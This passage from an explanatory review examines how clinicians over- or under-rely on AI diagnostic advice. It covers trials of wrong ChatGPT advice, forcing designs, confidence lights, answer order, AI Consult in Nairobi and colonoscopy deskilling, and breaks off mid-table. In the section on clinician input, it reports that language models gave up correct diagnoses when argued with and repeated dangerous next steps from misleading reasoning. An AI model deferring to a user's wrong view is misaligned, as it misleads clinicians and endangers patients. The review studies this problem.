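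Individual scores varied more in the group with flawed advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7, as one would expect if those physicians did well on some cases and badly on others.

The trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because the 14-point difference compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. A loss of 28 points on the flawed cases would put the score there at about 57%, still above the 42.6% that trained physicians scored without a language model in the team's first trial. That comparison is loose because the physicians were different and the cases may have been easier. A third group using only reference sources would have shown whether physicians did better without ChatGPT.

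### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnosis, replied that the drop resembles the ordinary effect of inaccurate information. If they are right, physicians who received the same errors in a textbook or a colleague's letter might have done just as badly.

Some features of the trial favour the first reading. The physicians chose whether to look at the advice, had other sources to check it against, and had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output. According to MedPath's trial record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers also meant trained doctors to be able to identify the errors. If the errors were identifiable, physicians who accepted one probably hadn't weighed the other evidence properly.

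The errors were intended to be identifiable, but physicians may not have been able to identify them. The researchers could test this by giving the altered recommendations to similar physicians and asking only whether each one contained a mistake. If most found the errors, the physicians in the trial probably didn't look hard enough. If few did, the trial would mainly show that physicians can't correct errors they don't know enough to recognize.

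Even careless acceptance of advice may have nothing to do with its coming from a machine. In another of Skitka's studies, seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

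With choices for the computer scored as +1 and choices for the gauges as −1, the average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They usually followed whichever source was more reliable, though some individuals leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. The students didn't discount contrary evidence when they saw it, so Skitka concluded that commission errors arise mainly because people fail to check other sources.

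The students gave automated information no extra weight when they saw it next to a rival source, which gives Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu some support. But a physician with a written case may have to find the rival evidence in a reference book or halfway down the patient's history, and may stop looking after reading a fluent answer from ChatGPT, as they might after hearing from a confident colleague.

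The trial shows that wrong advice from ChatGPT lowers trained physicians' scores. Testing whether the same advice from a person would lower them less would have required a third group that received the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name.

The distinction hardly matters to a patient with the wrong diagnosis. A teacher can allow for both readings by teaching clinicians how to test any proposed diagnosis, whatever its source.

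### What happened without the course is unknown

The trial also says little about whether the course worked. All 44 physicians had taken it, and the researchers randomised the errors. To judge the course, one would need to know how untrained physicians would have scored on the cases with flawed advice. Taking 57% as the trained physicians' score on those cases, the same result is compatible with very different courses:

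| If untrained physicians had scored | Then the course |
|---|---|
| **40%** | prevented a good deal of harm |
| **57%** | made no difference to the harm |
| **65%** | made physicians more trusting of bad advice |

The last possibility is plausible, because twenty hours of learning what ChatGPT can do, with hands-on practice, may well make people readier to use it. So the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it isn't evidence that training has no effect. The same team has since tested a behavioural nudge, again with physicians who had all received AI training.

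*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. Second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a diagnostic case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of the 185 students in the sample, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Students who started with the weakest answers gained most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve.

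The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who improved and those who got worse gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. They could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues sensibly suggest combining lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led debriefing. But every student heard the lecture, so the study can't show whether it raised the 65 or lowered the 26. The results also don't separate good chatbot advice from bad, so some of the 26 may have misapplied a correct answer.

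Skitka's experiment used students and simulated gauges, but it is better evidence about instruction than any of these medical studies because it varied the instruction itself and counted responses to wrong prompts separately.

A medical equivalent would not be hard to design. A hospital that plans to train all its physicians could choose half of them at random to take the course first, and test everyone before the other half begins. During the test, both groups would need to receive a mix of right and wrong advice from the AI.

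The main difficulty is size. Suppose untrained physicians accept half of all wrong recommendations and the course lowers that to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would have to make

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 decisions

on cases with wrong advice. At three such cases each, that means about 129 physicians per group, and more in practice, because one physician's decisions tend to resemble each other. A trial with 22 physicians per group, like the one in Pakistan, could reliably detect only a course that cut acceptance by about half.

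The physicians still waiting for the AI course could spend the same 20 hours studying general diagnostic reasoning, with no mention of AI. If they then resisted wrong advice as well as the physicians who took the AI course, the course's benefit would have come from better diagnosis rather than from learning about language models.

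## Procedures that make clinicians think before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes clinicians think at the moment of decision, whereas a lecture on automation bias may come months before they meet a wrong recommendation. Doctors used such steps before AI, including checklists, planned pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out at least one alternative. Software can impose the step, or clinicians can practise it until it becomes a habit.

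### Three ways to hold back the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing for AI advice. With the chest X-ray software, they might work like this:

| Design | What happens | What it interrupts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own answer first** | The doctor records a reading, then sees the marks and can revise it | Anchoring on the mark, and a search that stops at the marks | A second look at every film |
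| **Advice on request** | The marks appear only if the doctor clicks a button | Anchoring, if the doctor thinks before clicking | A doctor who never clicks misses the nodules that only the software found |
| **Enforced delay** | The marks appear after 30 seconds | Anchoring, if the doctor spends the wait reading the film | Up to 50 minutes over 100 films |

The participants were 199 online workers, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants received its suggestion and an explanation immediately, some received them under one of the three forcing designs, and others worked without AI.

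| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Correct when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Correct on all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but people who used it were still right much less often on these meals than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

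The last row implies that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right, because it helped so much when the AI was wrong yet left total accuracy almost unchanged. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that people were correct on about 72% of the other meals when they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing. These are rough estimates, but at these rates, if a better AI were wrong on only 5% of meals, forcing would lower total accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

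Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less. However, the people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose software by a satisfaction survey might pick the design that protects patients least from the AI's errors.

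Forcing also seemed to help people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, forcing raised this group's share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of picking the ingredient.

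### Weaker results in medicine

Results from health care are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias or add to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that appear too often.

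Recording an answer first also seems to have helped the breast radiologists in the Milan study very little. Without heatmaps, they followed altered AI recommendations almost as often as when they saw the advice at the start.

A clinician's own answer can also be wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with difficult sepsis cases, physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). A doctor who clings to a first answer in such cases will often reject good advice. Recording the answer helps if the doctor uses it to notice a disagreement with the AI and then looks for evidence that could settle it.

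### A traffic light for AI advice

Stopping to think about every recommendation takes time, so software might instead warn the doctor about those most likely to be wrong. The warning appears while the doctor is weighing the advice and is meant to reduce unjustified confidence in it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this approach with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. All the physicians had already been trained in AI, as had those in the team's earlier trial of graduates of the 20-hour course. Each physician judged six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a "nudge" that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and rated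 the particular recommendation with a red, orange or green light.

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI, 1.4 to 13.9; P = .016). If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it would average about 15 points on those cases. But the score also includes the cases with right advice, so the nudge could have helped even more when the advice was wrong and hurt when it was right. The confidence interval also includes benefits too small to matter.

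The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, because every physician in the treatment group received both parts. The accuracy figure might have made physicians more careful on every case, or they might have ignored it and paid attention only to the light. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need four groups: one with neither part, two with one part each, and one with both. With 72 physicians, each group would have only 18.

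A higher score also does not prove that the physicians thought harder, because a light that is usually right gives them new information, and a physician could score well by simply following it.

The light's color depends on ratings from AI models, which can also be wrong. According to the trial's registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings. GPT-5.1 was therefore rating its own model's advice. The software showed red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A general warning about AI errors stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

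If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 73% produce an orange light because they average 91%, although the 73% indicates serious doubt. If all three models make the same error about a rare disease, the light may turn green on a wrong diagnosis and give the physician a reason not to check it. If they give low ratings to an unusual but correct diagnosis, a red light may lead the physician into underreliance.

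Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for models to detect than errors ChatGPT makes, because at least one of the three raters has already found each of ChatGPT's errors convincing.

The trial's high error rate makes the light look more reliable than it would on a ward. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

| Per 100 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
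|---|---|---|
| **Red lights on wrong advice** | 40 | 8 |
| **Red lights on right advice** | 5 | 9 |
| **Chance that advice with a red light is wrong** | 89% | 47% |
| **Wrong advice without a red light** | 10 | 2 |

In the trial, a physician who rejected every recommendation with a red light would nearly always have been right. With a more accurate AI, the same physician would reject more good recommendations than bad ones. Physicians should therefore re-examine the evidence when they see a red light, and they shouldn't stop looking just because there isn't one.

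### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Writing down an answer first keeps the doctor's judgement independent, but a doctor who reads the AI's analysis first may start from a better list of diagnoses. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US doctors, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 given special instructions. The AI listed where its analysis agreed with or differed from the doctor's, and the points for and against each diagnosis.

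In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could read the model's analysis before giving their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then revised or kept them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Physicians with ordinary sources** | 75% |
| **AI second** | 82% |
| **AI first** | 85% |
| **AI alone** | 87% |

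(The 75% comes from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI's.)

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (P = .22). The AI-first group scored 8.9% better (P = .026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. That group also took about a minute less per case, though the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

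These results favour showing the AI's answer first, but mainly when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. The researchers inserted no errors, and the model alone outscored the unaided physicians by 12 points, so anchoring on its answers would usually raise a physician's score. Seeing the AI's answer first might do the most harm on cases where the AI was wrong.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice at least shows when the advice makes their answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the advice in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Researchers can't make the same count for the AI-first group because those physicians recorded no earlier answer.

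GPT-4 with the special instructions seems to have helped more than ordinary GPT-4, which raised scores by only two points in an earlier American trial with the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the new design. But the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with chatbots (8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial), and no one randomly assigned physicians to the old or the new version.

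### How a doctor's mistake reaches the model

A weakness of the AI-second order was that the model received the physicians' diagnoses before giving what the physicians thought was a second opinion. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases and only 3% of AI-first cases. The AI-second overlap was this high even though they had instructed the model to ignore the physician's answers when it did its own analysis.

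A doctor might see a man with chest pain and a swollen calf, suspect acid reflux, and mention this suspicion when asking a chatbot for possible diagnoses. If the chatbot puts reflux at the top of its list, the doctor may take this as confirmation and give no further attention to the swollen calf, which could mean that a blood clot has travelled to the lungs. The chatbot's apparent agreement makes the doctor's initial error harder to correct.

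Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, and then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning was expert and included the correct diagnosis. Sometimes it left out that diagnosis and proposed next steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous. The researchers still asked the model for its own analysis.

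Expert reasoning raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 points. Misleading reasoning lowered it by 5.4 points on average, but the models varied greatly:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning setting) |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in correct diagnoses after misleading reasoning** | −29.8 points | +0.2 points |
| **Potentially fatal next steps that the model repeated at least once in 20 runs** | 77.8% | 11.1% |

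The researchers also argued with the models. When they made a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one in 97% of runs, so a doctor who gets it to agree learns almost nothing about who was right. The versions of GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6% to 7% of runs, but when their own diagnosis was wrong, they accepted the correct one in only about 27%.

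Lopez and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors ask easily swayed models for an independent list of diagnoses before sharing their own thoughts. If a model rarely changes its answer, they advise treating that answer as a separate second opinion rather than discussing it with the model. The simulations used scripted reasoning, so they show how the models' answers change but not how often doctors would act on them. Doctors may also not know which kind of model their hospital's software uses, and an update could change it.

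### Keeping both answers independent

Advice to answer before seeing the AI's view seems to conflict with advice to let the AI answer before seeing the doctor's. A doctor can follow both by writing down an answer and withholding it from the model. For the man with chest pain, the procedure would be:

1. The doctor writes "reflux, about 70% sure" somewhere the model can't read it.
2. In a new conversation, the doctor gives the model the facts, including the swollen calf, and asks for possible diagnoses. The doctor doesn't mention reflux or ask a leading question such as "Could this be reflux?"
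3. The doctor compares the two answers and looks for a finding or test that could settle any important difference.
4. Only then does the doctor show the model the original reasoning and ask for criticism.

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's advice protects the doctor from anchoring on it, and withholding that answer from the AI keeps the doctor's mistakes out of its analysis. Each group in the trial by Everett and colleagues had only one of these protections. The AI-second group wrote their answers first but showed them to the model, while the AI-first group let the model answer independently but recorded nothing beforehand. A trial still needs to test both protections together.

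Withholding the doctor's answer from the model loses some of the 20-point gain from expert reasoning. But part of that gain probably came from the model repeating the expert's diagnosis, which doesn't help a doctor who already has the right one. The fourth step lets the model use the doctor's reasoning after each has recorded an independent answer.

A doctor who has to share an uncertain idea earlier can label it as uncertain. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the misleading input. With this statement, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of the misleading input, and they still benefited from expert reasoning. However, the statement didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

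The facts a doctor enters can also reflect what the doctor suspects. Someone who expects reflux may type in the chest pain and forget the calf symptoms. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work on difficult cases and found that they mostly used chatbots to look things up or confirm an idea. They often scanned the answer for one confirming detail and moved on. They engaged more deeply when they treated the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. Writing such a note could also make a doctor less likely to omit the calf symptoms, provided the doctor removes the usual line giving the suspected diagnosis.

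Hospital software could do much of this automatically, by storing the doctor's answer separately and sending the model only the record. It could also ask the model the same question many times. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. However, the filter kept only about 73% of the helpful steps, and running each case 20 times would cost more.

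Students can practise answering first before they treat patients, as they did in the exercise by Hayden and colleagues.

### A prompt when doctor and AI disagree

A doctor has to weigh evidence when comparing the two answers, and software can prompt the doctor to do it carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether reminders about responsibility help. They randomly assigned 105 Chinese physicians to four groups and analysed data from the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

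Every physician diagnosed ten written cases and, after each diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and explanation. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could revise the answer. The control group received no message about responsibility. Other physicians were told that they were fully responsible, or that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" group, physicians were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

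| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| **Full responsibility** | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| **Equal responsibility** | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| **Reminder at disagreement** | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Reminding physicians when they disagreed with the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (P = .004). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference, much as holding pilots accountable had failed to reduce their errors. Telling physicians that responsibility was shared equally left them far too confident or not confident enough, and may have lowered their accuracy (P = .07).

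Physicians who received the reminder agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the control group. The published results don't separate right advice from wrong, so they don't show whether the reminder protected physicians from wrong advice. If ChatGPT was usually right on these licensing-exam cases, the reminder may have worked mostly by reducing underreliance, which would be just as useful to a patient.

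The equal-responsibility group's results make that explanation less certain. Those physicians also changed their answers more often than the control group, about as often as the physicians who received the reminder, yet they were 22 points less accurate. They may have switched on the wrong cases, or chance may have exaggerated the difference between such small groups. The trial also had no group that saw a plain "check this again" message at each disagreement, so the mention of responsibility may have been unnecessary.

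Liu and Wu filed their plan before the experiment but entered it in a clinical trial registry only afterwards, and the journal's editor advises readers to judge claims about the main results carefully. A second trial with wrong advice in known cases would be worth running, because such a reminder takes only a few seconds. The reminder could become less effective with use, since physicians may learn to click past it.

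A prompt that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree can't help when both make the same mistake. In this experiment, physicians whose wrong diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next patient.

### A checklist to practise

A clinician could practice the following steps on old cases until they become routine. No trial has evaluated the whole sequence. Here, "tested" means only that researchers have tried the step or something close to it.

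| Step | Result behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Write down your answer and how sure you are before you open the advice** | Forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48% among laypeople, but did little or nothing in the psychiatric and breast-imaging studies | Tested, with mixed results |
| **Give a language model the full facts but not your diagnosis** | Misleading reasoning cost 21 model versions an average of 5.4 points | Tested on models, untested for doctors' decisions |
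| **If you must share an idea early, say that you are unsure of it** | This recovered correct diagnoses with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Tested on models, untested for doctors' decisions |
| **When you and the AI disagree, name the finding that would settle it and look for it** | A software reminder at disagreement raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.7% | Reminder tested, unprompted habit untested |
| **When you agree, name one other diagnosis that would be dangerous to miss** | Physicians who shared the AI's mistake had no further chance to correct it | Untested |
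| **Treat a red light as a reason to check, and a green light as no reason to stop** | A traffic light and an accuracy figure together raised scores by 7.6 points | Nudge tested, this rule untested |

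## Learning from daily use and keeping unaided skill

Clinicians who use the same software every day might learn when to trust it without any course or checklist. To do so, they would have to find out what was wrong with each patient, connect that with the software's advice, and work out what would have happened if they had decided differently. Ordinary clinical work often makes at least one of these steps difficult.

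### What a clinician finds out

A doctor who uses the chest X-ray software learns the outcome of some decisions much sooner than others:

| The doctor's decision | What the doctor finds out |
|---|---|
| **Accepts a correct mark** | The scan shows a nodule within days |
| **Accepts a false mark** | The scan shows no nodule within days |
| **Rejects a correct mark** | Usually nothing, until the nodule causes symptoms |
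| **Rejects a false mark** | Usually nothing |
| **Overlooks a nodule that the software also missed** | Usually nothing, until the nodule causes symptoms |

Underreliance on AI is harder to unlearn on the job than overreliance on its false marks. A doctor who accepts too many marks can learn from the needless follow-up scans that keep coming back clear, but one who dismisses every mark beside a rib gets no such feedback and may never discover that some of them were nodules.

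The right person may also not learn the outcome. The scan report might go to the patient's family doctor, and the record might not show whether the software had marked the spot.

When an AI recommends a treatment, even a prompt and happy outcome can mislead, because the patient might have recovered anyway. *When Success Is Not Enough*, a paper on how people judge treatments, sets out the comparison they need to make:

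effect of the treatment = share who recover with it − share who recover without it

If 70% of patients recover with a drug and 70% recover without it, the drug does not help patients recover. A doctor who gives it to every patient sees only the recovery rate with the drug.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed physicians immediate outcomes that were easy to connect with the AI's advice. They analysed the answers of 223 physicians in two online experiments about an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

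The labels were wrong. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well in both groups, and in the second it had no effect in either. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovery with the drug / without it** | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| **"Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug** | 89.3% | 78.3% |
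| **"Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug** | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| **Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive"** | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| **Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity"** | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| **Correct judgement for both groups** | 50 | 0 |

The physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Vinas and colleagues did not ask for this rating in the second experiment.

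Physicians who followed the labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered (0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20%), compared with 48% of the others. The gap came entirely from physicians treating the "highly sensitive" group more often. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

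That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without treatment. The average physician treated 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, enough cases to cast doubt on a large effect, but the average judgement was still 47 out of 100.

In the first experiment, the wrong labels led the average physician to give an effective drug to about ten fewer patients in the "low sensitivity" group. If the patients had been real, about five fewer of them would have recovered as a result.

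The physicians had no prior knowledge of the invented disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible in that position. Their experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a colleague, so they don't show that physicians believed the labels because they came from an AI.

On a ward, outcomes take longer to appear and patients differ in many more ways. A doctor can't withhold a drug just to test the AI's labels. A hospital is better placed to make the comparison because it can pool results from many doctors, adjust for differences between patients and tell the doctors what it found.

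### Fewer alerts in Nairobi

Clinicians in Kenya improved while using an AI every day. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult in 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses GPT-4o to check the record whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the history or the prescription. A green light means no concern, and a yellow light offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert signals a safety problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

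Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to have the tool. For the others, it ran in the background and recorded the alerts they would have received, without showing them.

At the start, 45% of visits in the AI group triggered a red alert the first time the tool checked some part of the record. By the end, 35% did. The figure stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Clinicians who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid some problems before any alert appeared, perhaps by recording vital signs that would have triggered one if missing.

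The hidden alerts make this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, because Penda was still adjusting the tool during the first month. But clinicians could have triggered fewer alerts by learning to write notes that satisfied the tool. Independent physicians therefore reviewed a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. These reductions include mistakes that clinicians corrected after an alert, so they don't measure learning alone. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

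Daily use alone did not produce these gains. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the other group, where the alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, offered individual coaching, and sent clinicians personal reports on how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. Penda had also made the software faster, so the drop was not due to the coaching and reports alone. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped write it.

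### Feedback on one's own work and feedback on the AI

AI Consult gave clinicians feedback on their own work. An alert about a missing blood pressure reading can teach clinicians to take one next time, but it doesn't teach them when AI Consult is wrong. To learn that, clinicians need feedback on which of its recommendations turned out to be right.

The independent physicians' reviews contained some of this information. They show how often a visit had an error in its diagnosis, treatment or choice of tests, depending on the last light the tool displayed for that part of the visit:

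| Last light | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| **Yellow** | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| **Green** | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

A red light for treatment was a fairly good sign of an error, but a green light did not reliably mean there was no error, because many visits with a green light also had one. The lights for tests seem to have been almost useless, since errors were about as common under green as under red. A clinician who knew this could take the treatment alerts seriously and check the choice of tests without relying on the tool. The figures are rough, because two physicians who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

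Penda's personal reports couldn't teach clinicians any of this. They counted every unresolved red alert against the clinician, including alerts that the clinician had rightly dismissed, so a clinician could get a perfect score by obeying them all. A report that separated right advice from wrong would be more useful. For a doctor who had used the X-ray software for a year, it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

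| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice that proved right** | 45 | 15 |
| **Advice that proved wrong** | 6 | 14 |

This doctor rejected a quarter of the right advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice, and so could improve on both. To produce the report, the hospital would have to follow up on the marks the doctor rejected, for example by asking a second radiologist to reread a random sample of those films. Otherwise it would hardly ever discover wrongly rejected marks like these 15. The software would also need to store the reading the doctor made before seeing the advice.

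### How trainees absorb an AI's mistakes

Trainees have less knowledge to draw on when questioning an AI, and they may adopt its mistakes. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 cells in two colours, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. All the students first learned and practised this rule.

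Half of the students then classified 60 samples with suggestions from an AI, and the other half did so alone. The AI was right on 50 samples but wrong on all ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. Nobody received feedback. Finally, all the students classified 25 new samples without the AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer.

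| | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors on the 40/60 mix, with the AI on for the first group** | 35% | 1% |
| **Errors on the 40/60 mix, with the AI off** | 26% | 1% |
| **Evenly mixed samples that students classified as the AI had classified the 40/60 mix** | 76% | 39% |

The students who worked alone made almost no errors, so using the AI had led the others to get an easy task wrong. Those who had used the AI also repeated its mistake on evenly mixed samples, which it had never classified for them. On the remaining samples, their error rate after using the AI was close to zero, slightly lower than the 2% among the students who had worked alone.

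Among students using the AI on the 40/60 mix, those who made more errors tended to rate it as more helpful (a correlation of 0.74). A hospital therefore shouldn't judge a teaching tool by how helpful trainees find it.

Vicente and colleagues tested the students immediately after removing the AI, so the results don't show whether the mistake would last for weeks. The students also never learned the correct answers. A teacher who revealed them after each case could probably prevent much of the damage.

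Trainees can also fail to acquire a skill even if they learn nothing false. For example, a trainee who has always seen polyps highlighted on the screen may never learn to search for them. Experienced doctors instead risk deskilling, which means losing a skill they already have.

### Unaided colonoscopy after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights polyps, and afterwards switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

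The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI, 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the endoscopists still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per examination, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

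The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the software. Sánchez notes that the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The mix did change somewhat, with a higher share of men in the second period. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients.

Even if the software caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. They may still have been able to recognise polyps but searched less carefully because they had grown used to being prompted. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI assistance. Retraining would then need to rebuild the habit of searching, whereas endoscopists who could no longer recognise flat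 polyps would need to study them again.

In another letter, also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong.

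Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also pointed out that a real decline would affect the trials that support the software. If endoscopists do worse without AI because they have grown used to it, comparing their aided and unaided examinations exaggerates the software's benefit.

A later trial in Norway found no significant decline in the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it and then without it again.

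| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
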